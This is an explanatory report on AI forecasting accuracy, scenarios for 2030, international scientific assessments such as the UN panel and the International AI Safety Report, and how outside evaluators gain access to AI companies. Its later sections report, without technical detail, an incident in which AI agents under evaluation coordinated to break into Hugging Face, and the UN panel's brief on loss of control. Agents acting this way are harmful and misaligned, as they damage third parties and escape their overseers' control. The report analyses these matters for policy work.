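$$(0.8 - 0)^2 = 0.64 \quad \text{if it does not}$$

Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. The rule rewards honest forecasts. If you believe an event has a 70% chance and say so, your expected score is 0.21. If you exaggerate to 90% to look bold, it worsens to 0.25.

The rule heavily penalizes misplaced confidence, as one question from the 2022 tournament shows. Superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave it 8.6%. AI systems did so in July 2025. As simple yes-or-no forecasts, these would score 0.95 and 0.84, far worse than the 0.25 for a 50% forecast. A forecaster's record needs many questions because a good forecaster can still miss one badly.

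### Metaculus and its AGI dates

Metaculus is an online platform that combines many users' forecasts into one. Its best-known AI question is when developers will announce the first general AI system. The system has to pass a long Turing test, in which judges try to tell it from a person, and do well on exam and programming questions. It must also be able to direct a robot that assembles a complicated model car, so an AI that could do every office job but not this task wouldn't qualify.

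In 2020 the platform's forecasters thought such a system was about fifty years away, but by early 2025 they thought it was about five. Their central date has since stayed in the early 2030s, even though models have kept improving. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of five types of expert, found that every group had shortened its estimates in recent years and that none was especially reliable.

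Nobody can score the AGI forecasts until AGI arrives, so users have to judge the platform by its other questions, which can also take years to resolve. In 2019 the funder Open Philanthropy commissioned a set of 111 AI questions with deadlines from six months to more than six years away. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) reports that 69 of them had resolved unambiguously by June 2023.

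People who forecast the near term accurately may not be more reliable about the distant future. Murphy and colleagues hope to use accuracy on near-term questions to judge who is more credible on later ones. In the 2022 tournament, however, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' short-term accuracy and their views on long-term risk. Neither the most accurate quarter of participants nor the least accurate quarter tended consistently towards more or less concern.

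Pooling forecasts helps. The median forecast in that tournament was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical participant's, but it didn't clearly beat trend extrapolation.

### AI systems as forecasters

AI systems now forecast well enough to change how much forecasting a small monitoring body can do. An AI system won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time on 5 September 2026, and others came second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

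A separate Metaculus contest, with results published on 1 December, sets a team of ten professional forecasters against the ten best bots. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that the professionals led by 0.26 points per question. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 94% of the time. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had led by 20 points. But individual humans still hold the top four places on the combined leaderboard. A team of all 274 bots did much worse than the team of the ten best.

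A monitoring body could therefore ask bots for hundreds of forecasts a week at little cost. It should first test the bots on its own subject, because a bot's performance in a contest about elections and sports is weak evidence of how well it predicts AI benchmarks. Testing a bot on past events is risky because its training data may include the outcomes.

### Scenarios for 2030

A scenario describes one way events could unfold, often so that officials can test a policy against it. In October 2023 the UK's Government Office for Science published five scenarios for 2030. Its staff consulted experts, picked five major uncertainties, including how capable AI becomes, how safe it is and who controls it, and built each scenario from a different combination of outcomes. In one scenario advanced AI behaves unpredictably, and in another AI falls short of expectations.

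The OECD's scenarios for 2030, published in early 2026, focus on AI capabilities. In the four scenarios, progress stalls, slows, continues at its recent pace or accelerates. The OECD uses its own capability scales to describe what AI could do in each, and considers all four plausible. Neither the British government nor the OECD assigns probabilities to its scenarios.

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, an American non-profit led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published *AI 2027*, a single detailed story with two endings. The team started from the present and repeatedly asked what would happen next, drawing on trend extrapolations, role-playing exercises and comments from outside experts. In the story, AI systems take over AI research during 2027 and progress becomes extremely fast. The team didn't assign a probability to the story as a whole, but it published separate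 probability forecasts for the main milestones.

In *My AI Opinions* on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander, a co-author of *AI 2027*, gives AGI only a 25% chance of arriving in 2027, although readers easily took the title for a prediction that it would. He gives it an even chance of arriving by 2034 and a 75% chance by 2045, defining AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. A very detailed story is unlikely to come true as a whole, because each added detail could turn out differently.

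A detailed scenario can also be checked against events. In early 2026 Kokotajlo and his co-author Eli Lifland reviewed the story's predictions for 2025 and judged that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, and that most of the qualitative predictions were on track. At that pace, a milestone that the story placed two years after publication would take about three. They were grading their own predictions, and different measures would have given a different percentage. Still, nobody can calculate such a figure for the OECD's scenarios. Those range from stalled to accelerating progress, so the set can hardly turn out wrong. A ministry can use it to test its plans, but can learn little from it about which future to expect.

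The project also helped collect forecasts for 2025 from other people. The combined forecasts were about right on benchmarks, too low on AI companies' revenue growth and too high on how much the public would care about AI, according to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*.

### Forecasting what governments will do

Organisations rarely publish forecasts of AI policy, and even more rarely check them. Researchers at the Takshashila Institution, an Indian think tank, did both. In *State of AI Governance, 2025* (Goswami, Reddy and colleagues, 2026), they judged that of the eleven predictions in their previous annual report, six were accurate, four were partly accurate and one was wrong. The success rate is 55% if partly accurate predictions count as failures, or 91% if they count as successes.

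Their one wrong forecast was about India, their own country. They had predicted with high confidence that the computing power the government subsidises would go underused for lack of demand. Instead, the scheme grew to 38,000 chips and more than 300 users, and most of the money went to training Indian models.

Their confidence labels didn't help a reader pick the safer predictions.

| Confidence | Accurate | Partly accurate | Wrong |
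|---|---|---|---|
| High | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Moderate | 4 | 2 | 0 |

Eleven predictions are too few to show that the labels were backwards, but they give no sign that "high" meant more reliable.

Some of the grades are debatable. The researchers predicted that American restrictions on chip sales to China wouldn't escalate, because the Chinese developer DeepSeek had made the newest chips less important. The restrictions did ease, but for diplomatic and economic reasons, so Goswami and colleagues called the prediction partly accurate. A government that had relied on it would still have misjudged what might reverse the policy. Another prediction, that regulation would put innovation ahead of individual rights, is so broad that events in almost any year could confirm it.

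The same report makes fifteen predictions for 2026, nine of them with high confidence. One, that companies and some member states will keep pressing to weaken the EU's AI Act, is almost certain to come true. The prediction that several American states will sue over a presidential order against state AI laws is more useful, because anyone can check it in court records. Both would be better with a probability and a deadline. LEAP's ninth survey included a more precise question of this kind, about when a major government will restrict the release of an AI model. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes that survey.

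Officials often need a conditional forecast, an estimate of how likely an outcome is if they adopt a certain policy. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI forecasters did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. The institute's experts think AI forecasters have since improved but are still behind the best humans.

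Even an accurate conditional forecast may mislead. Suppose forecasters correctly predicted that countries that license AI developers would have more incidents than countries that don't. Licensing may have failed, or governments may have introduced it because they already expected trouble. The forecast would be a reason to drop the policy only if licensing had failed.

### Where forecasters were too slow and too fast

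Experts have repeatedly underestimated AI's scores on tests. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% to the results AI later achieved on four measures, and AI experts gave 24.6%. The same people were too optimistic about climate technology, so their AI forecasts weren't low simply because they were cautious about every technology. They expected machines to remove 0.32 to 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the actual figure was 0.01 million.

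LEAP's experts have made similar errors since. *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), from the unsigned website AI Forecast Ledger, records that prominent individuals have more often predicted faster progress than occurred.

| Forecast | What happened | Error |
|---|---|---|
| LEAP experts, late 2025: 14% on a hard programming benchmark in 2026, 33% by 2030 | A model scored 33% soon after the survey closed | Too slow |
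| LEAP experts, 2025: 75% on FrontierMath's ordinary tiers by 2030 | By September 2026 a model scored 97.6% on the hardest tier | Almost certainly too slow |
| Geoffrey Hinton, AI researcher: radiologists obsolete by 2021 | Hospitals still employed them | Too fast |
| Elon Musk, head of xAI: AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025 | It wasn't | Too fast |
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic: AI writes 90% of code by 2025 | The site judged that it didn't | Too fast |

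The programming result is a smaller advance than the score suggests. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* concluded that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress. A reader replied that the test had only 15 problems, so 33% means five of them. Earlier models had solved one each, and three different problems between them. The new model scored five times the old record but added only two problems to those AI had already solved.

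The list of overconfident leaders is also biased, because the website sets out to log the loudest predictions, which tend to be extreme. By September 2026 it had settled only five of its eleven predictions and judged four of them wrong. The correct one was the gold medal in mathematics, which the superforecasters had thought very unlikely.

Forecasts that proved too slow were mostly about test scores, while those that proved too fast were mostly about jobs and everyday work. Both errors could arise because people underestimate how quickly models master tasks that a computer can mark, and then overestimate how soon those skills will let models replace radiologists or programmers. A monitoring body should keep separate records for the two kinds of question, because an expert who was right about benchmarks may still be wrong about employment.

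### Why the dates are so far apart

Forecasts of when AGI will arrive differ partly because they define it differently, and stricter definitions give much later dates. In October 2026 the publication Cybernews asked 103 AI researchers about AGI, defined as a system that performs a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 22.3% of them said it already existed.

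| What has to happen | Who answered | Even chance by |
|---|---|---|
| AI is intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs | Scott Alexander | 2034 |
| Machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | AI Impacts' respondents | 2042 |
| AI beats top professionals in every non-physical occupation, and the panel agrees | LEAP experts | 2050, if before 2100 |
| Machines could do every occupation | AI Impacts' respondents | 2098 |

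The second and fourth rows come from the same survey, but their answers are 56 years apart. This is puzzling because an occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task better and more cheaply should also be able to do every occupation. AI Impacts doesn't know why the answers differ, as Portfolio notes, though differences in definition and wording may contribute. "Occupation" may make people think of a doctor's relationship with her patients, or of jobs that society will want to reserve for humans. A minister could therefore quote either date as the opinion of AI researchers.

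Experts disagree even when they all answer the same precise question, so definitions can't explain the whole gap. LEAP asked what share of American sales of newly approved drugs in 2040 would come from drugs discovered with recent AI methods. A quarter of the experts said 50% or more, and another quarter said 10% or less. Across LEAP's early questions, about half of the total variation in forecasts came from disagreement between experts, and the rest came from each expert's own uncertainty.

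Much of this disagreement is about what will hold AI back. People who predict early dates expect AI to speed up AI research, so that each generation of models helps to build the next one sooner. According to Murphy and colleagues, leaders of frontier companies predict human-level or superhuman AI between 2026 and 2029. People who predict later dates think models may run short of good training data, especially at the highest levels of human ability, where few examples exist. They also think models may need a better way to keep learning after training. In the Cybernews survey, 52.4% of the researchers thought AGI required a fundamental breakthrough, and 19.4% thought current methods were enough.

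The two views conflict most directly over computing power. If AI systems can do the work of thousands of researchers but have too few chips to run their experiments, Alexander thinks progress could either stall or become extremely fast, and he says nobody knows which. He expects computing power to run short around 2028. The case for early dates will be stronger if researchers keep finding better training methods at the same rate through such a shortage, and late dates will be more plausible if their discoveries slow down with the supply of chips.

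Adoption is a second bottleneck, which comes after AGI. Alexander gives a 25% chance that AI will go from being able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs to actually doing half of them in less than three years, and a 50% chance that this will take less than ten. Regulation, training and the time companies need to reorganise could all slow the change. Two forecasters may therefore agree that AGI will arrive in 2034 and still disagree by a decade about when a labour ministry will see its effects in the employment figures.

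## Reports that weigh all the evidence for governments

A minister preparing an AI law may have country rankings, benchmark charts and forecasts, some of which will contradict each other. Few ministries have staff who can work out which to believe. A statistical yearbook gathers the numbers in one place. A scientific assessment goes further because appointed experts judge what existing research supports. They write for governments but don't prescribe policy.

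### The AI Index as a statistical yearbook

Stanford University's AI Index is the best-known annual report on AI. Its staff collect some of the data themselves, for instance by searching legislative records for laws that mention AI. Much of the rest comes from organisations that specialise in one kind of data. Recent editions have taken data on notable models from Epoch AI, on incidents from the AI Incident Database, and on job advertisements from the labour-market firm Lightcast.

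The Index's figures therefore depend on other organizations' rules for what to count. Epoch AI counts a model as notable if, for example, it advanced the state of the art, attracted many citations or had historical importance, and someone has to judge each case. The Index's own rule for counting laws is looser than that of the AGORA database, whose screeners reject laws that mention AI only in passing. A yearbook also presents figures of very different quality in the same way. A count of incidents that depends on press attention can appear a few pages from a count of patents taken from official registers.

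Figures can change as they pass from one publication to the next. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI gave higher counts of notable models for 2025 than press coverage of the AI Index did, although it cited the same edition of the Index. The most likely explanation is that Epoch AI kept adding models to its records and the higher counts come from a later version. Both sets of figures show a similar ratio of US to Chinese models, but this doesn't confirm either set because both probably come from the same database.

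### How experts write the International AI Safety Report

Governments at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, England, commissioned a scientific assessment of advanced AI. The UK government published an interim version, the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, in May 2024. Its 75 contributors wrote in the executive summary that they still disagreed on both major and minor questions about AI's capabilities, its risks and how to reduce them. The first full report followed in January 2025, before a summit in Paris. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) published the second, the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, in February.

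Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, leads a writing team of more than 30 people. Outside specialists comment on early drafts of each part. A combined draft then goes to senior researchers, companies, civil society groups, and an advisory panel nominated by governments and international organisations. The writers decide which comments to accept, so governments can criticise the text but can't veto it. The list of nominating bodies includes 29 countries, among them China, and three organisations. It doesn't include the United States, where companies build most frontier models.

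The published text doesn't necessarily represent the views of any one contributor, and Bengio has final responsibility for it. The senior advisers include Geoffrey Hinton, who has warned that AI could escape human control, and Arvind Narayanan, who is sceptical of such predictions. Readers can't see which advisers objected to a given paragraph. When contributors disagree, the writers set out more than one possibility. For instance, they consider it plausible that AI progress up to 2030 will slow down, continue at its recent pace or accelerate dramatically, and they use the OECD's scenarios and the Forecasting Research Institute's forecasts to make those possibilities specific.

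The reports also separate what researchers have shown from what they haven't. According to the reports, the use of AI for fraud, blackmail and fake intimate images is well documented, but systematic data on how often it happens are limited. Several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests couldn't rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Failing to rule out that risk is weaker evidence than showing that a novice could succeed, and a summary that treated the two as the same would mislead a minister.

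The 2026 edition covers less than its predecessor. Bengio and colleagues limited it to risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities and dropped bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects, partly to complement the UN's new panel. They also publish shorter reports between editions. The first, a Key Update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), appeared in October 2025. Bengio wrote in its foreword that important changes can now happen within months or even weeks.

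### Following one claim from the study to the summary

Bengio and colleagues list progress in coding among the main developments since the first report. They write that AI agents can now "reliably" finish some tasks that would take a human programmer about 30 minutes, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. The claim almost certainly comes from METR's time horizons. Claude Opus 4.5, one of the best models of late 2025, had an 80% horizon of 27 minutes and a 50% horizon of 289 minutes.

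"Reliably" therefore appears to mean four times out of five. At a 50% success rate, the same research would have given a figure of nearly five hours, more than ten times as long. The stricter threshold suits a government considering programmers' jobs, since an employer needs work that is usually right. It is much less useful for assessing hacking risks, because an attacker can try repeatedly and needs to succeed only once.

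The word "some" accounts for the other limits of METR's tasks, such as the need for a computer to score them. The claim was also soon out of date. By 8 May, METR's 80% horizon for Claude Mythos Preview was just over three hours, about six times the figure published in February, although METR had changed some of its tasks in between.

In July the UN panel summarised METR's research in its own report. It wrote that the length of certain software tasks that AI systems can accomplish had doubled every four to seven months, and that agents would "soon" complete tasks that take programmers days or weeks if this continued. The success rate had dropped out, yet the meaning of "soon" depends on it. Starting from Opus 4.5 in November 2025, the time $t$ until the horizon reaches a 40-hour week, or 2,400 minutes, is

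$$t = d \times \log_2\frac{2400}{h}$$

where $d$ is the doubling time in months and $h$ is the starting horizon in minutes.

| Success rate | Starting horizon | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 289 minutes | 12 months | 21 months |
| 80% | 27 minutes | 26 months | 45 months |

"Soon" could thus mean one year or nearly four. METR's later estimate, from November 2026, was about a working week, which fits the shortest of these times, though METR had again changed the tasks. At the launch of the UN report, Bengio simplified the finding further, saying that progress doubles every few months on some metrics. Each version is defensible, but an official who wants to use the number for planning has to consult METR's own estimates.

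### The UN panel's preliminary report

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025 and appointed its 40 members to three-year terms in February 2026. The members come from all five of the UN's regional groups and serve as individuals. Their task is to assess existing research, and the founding resolution excludes military AI from the Panel's work.

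The Panel had to work fast because governments were going to discuss the results in Geneva in early July. After a first meeting in March, it held a three-day session in person and more than 60 meetings online. Maria Ressa, the Filipino journalist who chairs the Panel with Bengio, said at the launch that they wrote the report in about a month and a half and used figures up to May, according to a United Nations transcript.

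The report covers seven domains:

- AI science and its likely direction
- uses in science, health, education and agriculture
- the economy
- security and the environment
- human rights, information and democracy
- culture, personal autonomy and child safety
- governance and reliability

Across several of these domains, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI found that AI helps most where working institutions already exist. In India, AI has screened more than 600,000 people for an eye disease caused by diabetes, and thousands of them kept their sight because a care network was ready to treat them. Language is a common obstacle. In Tigrinya, which 7 to 9 million people speak in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, machine translation turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides". The Panel also counted more than 40 types of instrument for governing AI and found that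 these instruments rarely come with a measure of whether they work, much as Aaronson had found for national programmes.

The Panel's members declare a broad consensus, but none of them has to endorse every point. Ressa called the text the minimum on which they all agree, which is a stronger claim than the disclaimer supports. She also said that the most contested findings needed the most evidence and negotiation. This process protects the report against exaggeration, but it may also keep out a serious risk that only half the members believe in, so governments shouldn't assume that a danger is small because the report omits it.

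The Panel makes no recommendations. When a reporter asked why it hadn't proposed an international body to test models before release, Bengio replied that recommendations would politicise the work and damage the members' ability to present evidence. The report still contains a little advice. The Panel calls a UN platform for dialogue with AI developers "one promising option" and writes that a global AI fund, which UN Secretary-General António Guterres had proposed, may help poorer countries. Guterres told governments at the launch not to wait.

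Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technologies, said in a statement released by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) that the report's findings were now "independently verified". The Panel didn't repeat any of the studies it used, so "independently reviewed" would be more accurate. It also relied partly on other reviews, citing the International AI Safety Report for the claim that assurance of safety depends largely on developers' goodwill. That report and the AI Index each appear twice in the reference list, so counting references would overstate the number of separate sources.

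### What the panel couldn't conclude

The Panel lists seven areas in which it can't yet draw confident conclusions. Some need more research. Economists don't know whether faster work on single tasks will raise the productivity of whole economies, and nobody knows under what conditions AI could help someone start a pandemic. It is also unclear how millions of private conversations with chatbots together affect what a society believes or how its citizens take part in politics.

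Other gaps exist because nobody collects the data in a usable form. AI companies don't report energy and water use by a common standard, and few governments evaluate their own AI rules. The remaining gaps concern AI's effect on jobs and the full impact of its supply chain, from mining to discarded hardware. A government could close some of the reporting gaps fairly quickly by requiring companies to publish figures, but more data alone won't establish how AI will affect productivity in ten years.

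The Panel's conclusion about jobs changes within its report. In its main findings, the Panel compares two studies. One found a relative fall of roughly 15% in employment among Americans aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI. The other found almost no effect on employment, hours or wages in Denmark. The Panel reads the contrast as evidence that the same technology has different results under different institutions.

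That conclusion goes further than the two studies allow, because they measured different groups. If young people make up a tenth of the workers in an exposed occupation, a 15% fall among them lowers total employment there by only 1.5%, which a study of all ages could easily miss. Denmark's institutions may explain the difference, but a fair test would compare workers of the same age in both countries. The Panel is more cautious in its list of gaps, where it writes that current research allows no clear conclusion about how AI affects the labour market. A minister who reads only the first passage may credit institutions with protecting jobs that AI hadn't yet threatened.

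### The evidence dilemma

The Panel takes up a problem that Bengio and colleagues call the evidence dilemma. Policymakers need evidence to make good decisions about AI, but if they wait for conclusive evidence, they may miss the chance to prevent harm. The Panel mostly stresses the risk of waiting. Bengio and colleagues add that governments that act too early may entrench measures that don't work.

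These delays can add up until a law applies to systems very different from the ones researchers studied. Suppose researchers need a year to study a new harm, an annual assessment includes their work up to a year later, and a parliament then takes a year to pass a law. In those three years, a time horizon of one hour would grow to about 35 hours if it doubled every seven months and to 512 hours if it doubled every four.

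A simple calculation shows why a government might act before it has proof. Suppose a rule costs 10 units and a suspected harm would cost 100. If the government acts now, it pays 10 and prevents all the harm. If it waits for proof and the harm turns out to be real, it pays for the rule anyway and prevents only half the harm. If $p$ is the probability that the harm is real, waiting costs on average

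$$p \times (50 + 10) = 60p$$

Acting now is better whenever $p$ is above one in six, or about 17%. But if an early rule is clumsy and hard to repeal, and this adds 20 units to the loss from acting now, then acting now is better only when $p$ is above 50%. The numbers are invented, but they show why a government needs an assessment to estimate how likely the harm is, how much of it would still be preventable later, and how easily the government could reverse an early measure. A statement that the evidence is inconclusive provides none of these estimates.

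The Panel considers the dilemma serious but "not insurmountable". It points to tests that evaluators keep updating as models improve, methods for detecting dangerous behaviour inside a model, and continuous measurement after release. These would provide evidence of a harm sooner, though they would not speed up legislation.

### The first thematic brief

The Panel can also publish thematic briefs between its annual reports. It released the first on 21 September 2026, about ten weeks after AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) summarises the brief. The Panel defines loss of control as a situation in which humans can't reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. Researchers had long warned that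 this could happen if a system had a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it. The Panel found all three in the incident.

The brief separates what has happened from what might happen with more capable agents. The Panel doesn't predict a severe loss of control, but it also doesn't take the uncertainty as evidence that AI will stay controllable. The press release used stronger language and described the traditional model of safeguarding as "unravelling". At an event the same day, Joelle Barral, a Panel member who works at Google DeepMind, said that investing in fear was "not that helpful". Bengio distinguished what scientists know about AI's risks from what they can plausibly extrapolate, which experts still disagree about, according to The Straits Times' *UN AI experts warn against ‘apocalyptic’ rhetoric on risks*.

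Ten weeks is very fast for a scientific body, but the briefs go through less scientific scrutiny than the annual reports, as the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* points out. The Panel also released this one as an advance unedited version. The brief's influence is hard to judge. On the day it came out, 22 countries adopted a declaration that AI must remain under human direction and control, dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance* reported. They must have negotiated the text earlier, so the brief is unlikely to have prompted it.

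The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI plans further briefs on subjects such as child safety, the environment and the effectiveness of AI rules, but it doesn't appear to have published a second one yet. Its next annual report is due before governments meet again in New York in May 2027, according to the web page for the Panel's *Preliminary Report*.

### The proposals behind these bodies

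In *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023), Ho, Barnhart and colleagues proposed a Commission on Frontier AI, an intergovernmental body that would build expert consensus on the opportunities and risks of advanced AI. They expected its main difficulties to be political pressure and a shortage of research. Bengio, a co-author, now leads or co-leads both of the main international assessments.

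In *The Case for a Global AI Observatory* (2023), Mulgan, Malone and colleagues proposed a body that would do more than write reports, and set out six activities for it. By 2026 various organisations were doing parts of most of these activities.

| Proposed activity | Nearest equivalent in 2026 |
|---|---|
| A global database of incidents in a standard format | AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor, which use different definitions |
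| A register of the most important AI systems | The EU's list of models with systemic risk, for the EU only |
| Shared data on spending, places and uses | AI Index and Epoch AI |
| Working groups on areas such as jobs and education | The UN panel's seven domains |
| Policy options and help with legislation | The OECD's AI Policy Toolkit |
| An annual report on the state of AI | The UN panel's annual report |

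The main drawback of this division is that the parts aren't connected. The UN panel can't use a register to look up how many people use a system involved in an incident, as an observatory with both incident records and a register could. But keeping policy advice out of the annual report gives governments less reason to dispute the science.

*The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (2024), by Pouget, Dennis and colleagues at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Oxford University and other institutions, argues for more than one assessment. The UN can involve every country and cover many subjects, but it tends to be slow and political. A smaller group of scientists can examine the risks of advanced AI faster and in more depth, but fewer governments will feel that the results are theirs. In 2026 there is a broad UN report and a narrower one on the risks of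 advanced AI, much as the paper proposed.

A second assessment is most useful if it can reveal mistakes in the first, but there is a large overlap between the people who work on these two. Besides Bengio, two members of the UN panel, Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, are senior advisers to the International AI Safety Report. Nestor Maslej, who edited earlier editions of the AI Index, is one of the report's core writers. Such people are hard to replace in a small field, but the overlap means that agreement between the two assessments gives governments weaker evidence than agreement between independent ones would.

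### The comparison with the climate panel

People who propose a scientific body for AI often cite the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which has assessed climate science for governments since 1988. Governments help choose its questions, review its drafts and approve its summaries for policymakers, while scientists assess the evidence. A government that has approved a summary can't easily reject it later. However, each assessment cycle takes six to seven years, and the Council on Foreign Relations notes that approval has become harder as climate change has become more politicised.

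The UN's AI panel reports every year, and governments do not approve its text. Developing countries wanted governments to have a limited role in guiding the panel, but richer countries firmly opposed any channel for political influence. The lack of government approval is part of the reason the panel can report quickly. It is also part of the reason governments are less committed to the findings, since they can praise a report without accepting any of them.

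Roberts objects that nearly two decades of scientific assessments preceded the IPCC. Its first authors could draw on a mature field, whereas the UN's AI panel could draw on about two years of international assessments, counting from the 2024 interim report. Both 2026 reports partly answer this objection by presenting disagreements and gaps openly instead of claiming that the science is settled. They are less precise about their confidence than the IPCC, which uses "likely" for a probability of at least 66% and "very likely" for at least 90%. The UN panel writes in its executive summary that the gap between AI's capabilities and the management of its risks "may lead to catastrophic outcomes", but gives no probability.

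Waiting for the field to mature wouldn't solve the problem either. Each climate assessment could build on the last because carbon dioxide absorbs heat the same way it did in 1970, but many of the AI models that researchers tested for the 2024 interim report are already obsolete. Knowledge of methods, such as which tests predict behaviour in ordinary use, can accumulate over twenty years, and early assessments can help most by recording which of their judgements turned out to be wrong.

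Bak-Coleman and colleagues raised a different difficulty when they proposed an IPCC-like body for digital technology in *Nature* in 2023. Climate scientists can measure the atmosphere themselves, but technology companies hold the data that researchers need to study their products. The 2026 reports mostly show that this problem remains. The UN panel writes that government experts mainly receive the test data that developers choose to share. Bengio and colleagues rely on companies' own security analyses for some of their evidence that criminals and state-linked groups use AI in cyberattacks. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft reviewed the draft of their report and could correct its errors, but did not have to supply missing facts.

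The brief on the Hugging Face attack depended on the same goodwill. It reported that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. These figures match those METR published in August, after an investigation that would hardly have been possible without OpenAI's records. If OpenAI had withheld them, the Panel could have described the damage at Hugging Face but not how the agents worked together to cause it.

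## Access, funding and independence of monitoring bodies

OpenAI chose to let investigators in after the Hugging Face attack. Most monitoring bodies depend on similar voluntary help, because they need other people's data and money and sometimes their permission to publish. Stix describes a resulting dilemma over whether to work on request or choose subjects independently. An analyser that works on request has a client who will probably read its report, but the client also shapes the question. An analyser that chooses its own subjects can look for problems nobody has asked about, but officials may ignore it and companies may refuse to talk to it.

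What such a body can see depends largely on whether it works from public information, voluntary agreements or legal powers.

### Public information

A monitoring body that uses only public information does not need anyone's consent. *Keeping an eye on AI* (2023), by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, reviewed seven trackers of this kind, including the AI Index and Epoch AI's database of models. Some relied on unpaid volunteers or came from small organisations that might not continue, and some had already stopped.

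Companies also decide what information about their models becomes public. OpenAI withheld GPT-4's size, hardware and training compute in March 2023, citing competition and safety. The Ada Lovelace Institute concluded that the British government should collect such information itself. Companies might trust a government with commercial secrets, and if they don't, it can pass a law requiring disclosure.

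### What Britain's advisers proposed

The institute recommended that the government start with small pilot projects: opening a public repository of AI harms, tracking demand for computing power, and asking leading developers to say when they begin large training runs.

Mulani and Whittlestone worked out a similar idea in more detail in *Proposing a Foundation Model Information-Sharing Regime for the UK*, written for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation. Developers would report to the government's Office for Artificial Intelligence before, during and after training. The reports would list the tests run on the model and their results, the number and type of chips, and the location of the computers. The first report would ideally arrive at least a month before training started. A policy manager and two technical experts would analyse the reports and advise the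 rest of government.

Mulani and Whittlestone wanted the scheme to be voluntary, partly because they thought a legal duty might reduce the amount and quality of what companies shared. They also saw a risk that companies would avoid tests likely to reveal something alarming. To prevent this, they suggested that the government promise to limit how it used the information, and perhaps protect companies from liability.

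Three developers promised the British government early access to their models in the week the two proposals were published. The promise came first, so neither proposal can be credited with it. The government built on the promise by creating an institute that tests models before release, with more than 100 technical staff rather than a team of three. The government has not set up a public scheme for training-run reports or a national repository of AI harms. Mulani and Whittlestone had warned that early access couldn't replace the reports, because officials would learn about a model only after its developer had trained it.

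### Voluntary access for governments

Britain's AI Security Institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and has a budget of about £66 million a year. It was not set up by statute and can't make a company hand over a model. CAISI, its American counterpart, is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Its initial funding from Congress, in 2024, was up to $10 million. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes the company's agreements with both institutes as voluntary.

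Such promises can take a long time to produce results. In August 2024 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced early access for the American institute, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI gives US government early access to new frontier AI models*. In November the American and British institutes published their first joint pre-release test of a model, 17 months after the promise to Britain.

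By 2026 the British institute was testing Anthropic's newest models months before the EU's cybersecurity agency got access to them. The institute's technical staff and established relationship with the company probably helped. But such relationships are voluntary, so a developer can refuse to enter one or end it later.

### Outside evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to bring independent evaluators into the company. Sam Altman then promised "employee-like access" at OpenAI. That month both companies also signed a White House accord that included a voluntary commitment to work with an outside auditor or evaluator.

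Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why evaluators wanted to be embedded in AI companies. Until recently, companies often gave them only the finished model, shortly before release. The Hugging Face attack happened much earlier in development, so a test of the finished model couldn't have caught it. Some dangers arise while a company uses a model internally. Others depend as much on the company's procedures as on the model, such as whether the company monitors every use.

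The *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), by the evaluator METR, drew on access to the most capable internal models of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Anthropic had also given METR internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees for an earlier review of one of its risk reports. But METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that Anthropic's February 2026 report relied substantially on non-public evidence, and that METR had not reviewed whether leaving that evidence out was appropriate.

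Anthropic has since gone further, and by mid-October had given six METR employees company computers, office space and access to internal systems roughly equivalent to that of its own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. METR still cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Earlier that week, Reuters had reported that both companies sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic became more open as the talks went on and gave up any veto over METR's findings.

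OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. The terms vary widely, even within one company. The table also includes SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit that reviews part of Anthropic's risk reports.

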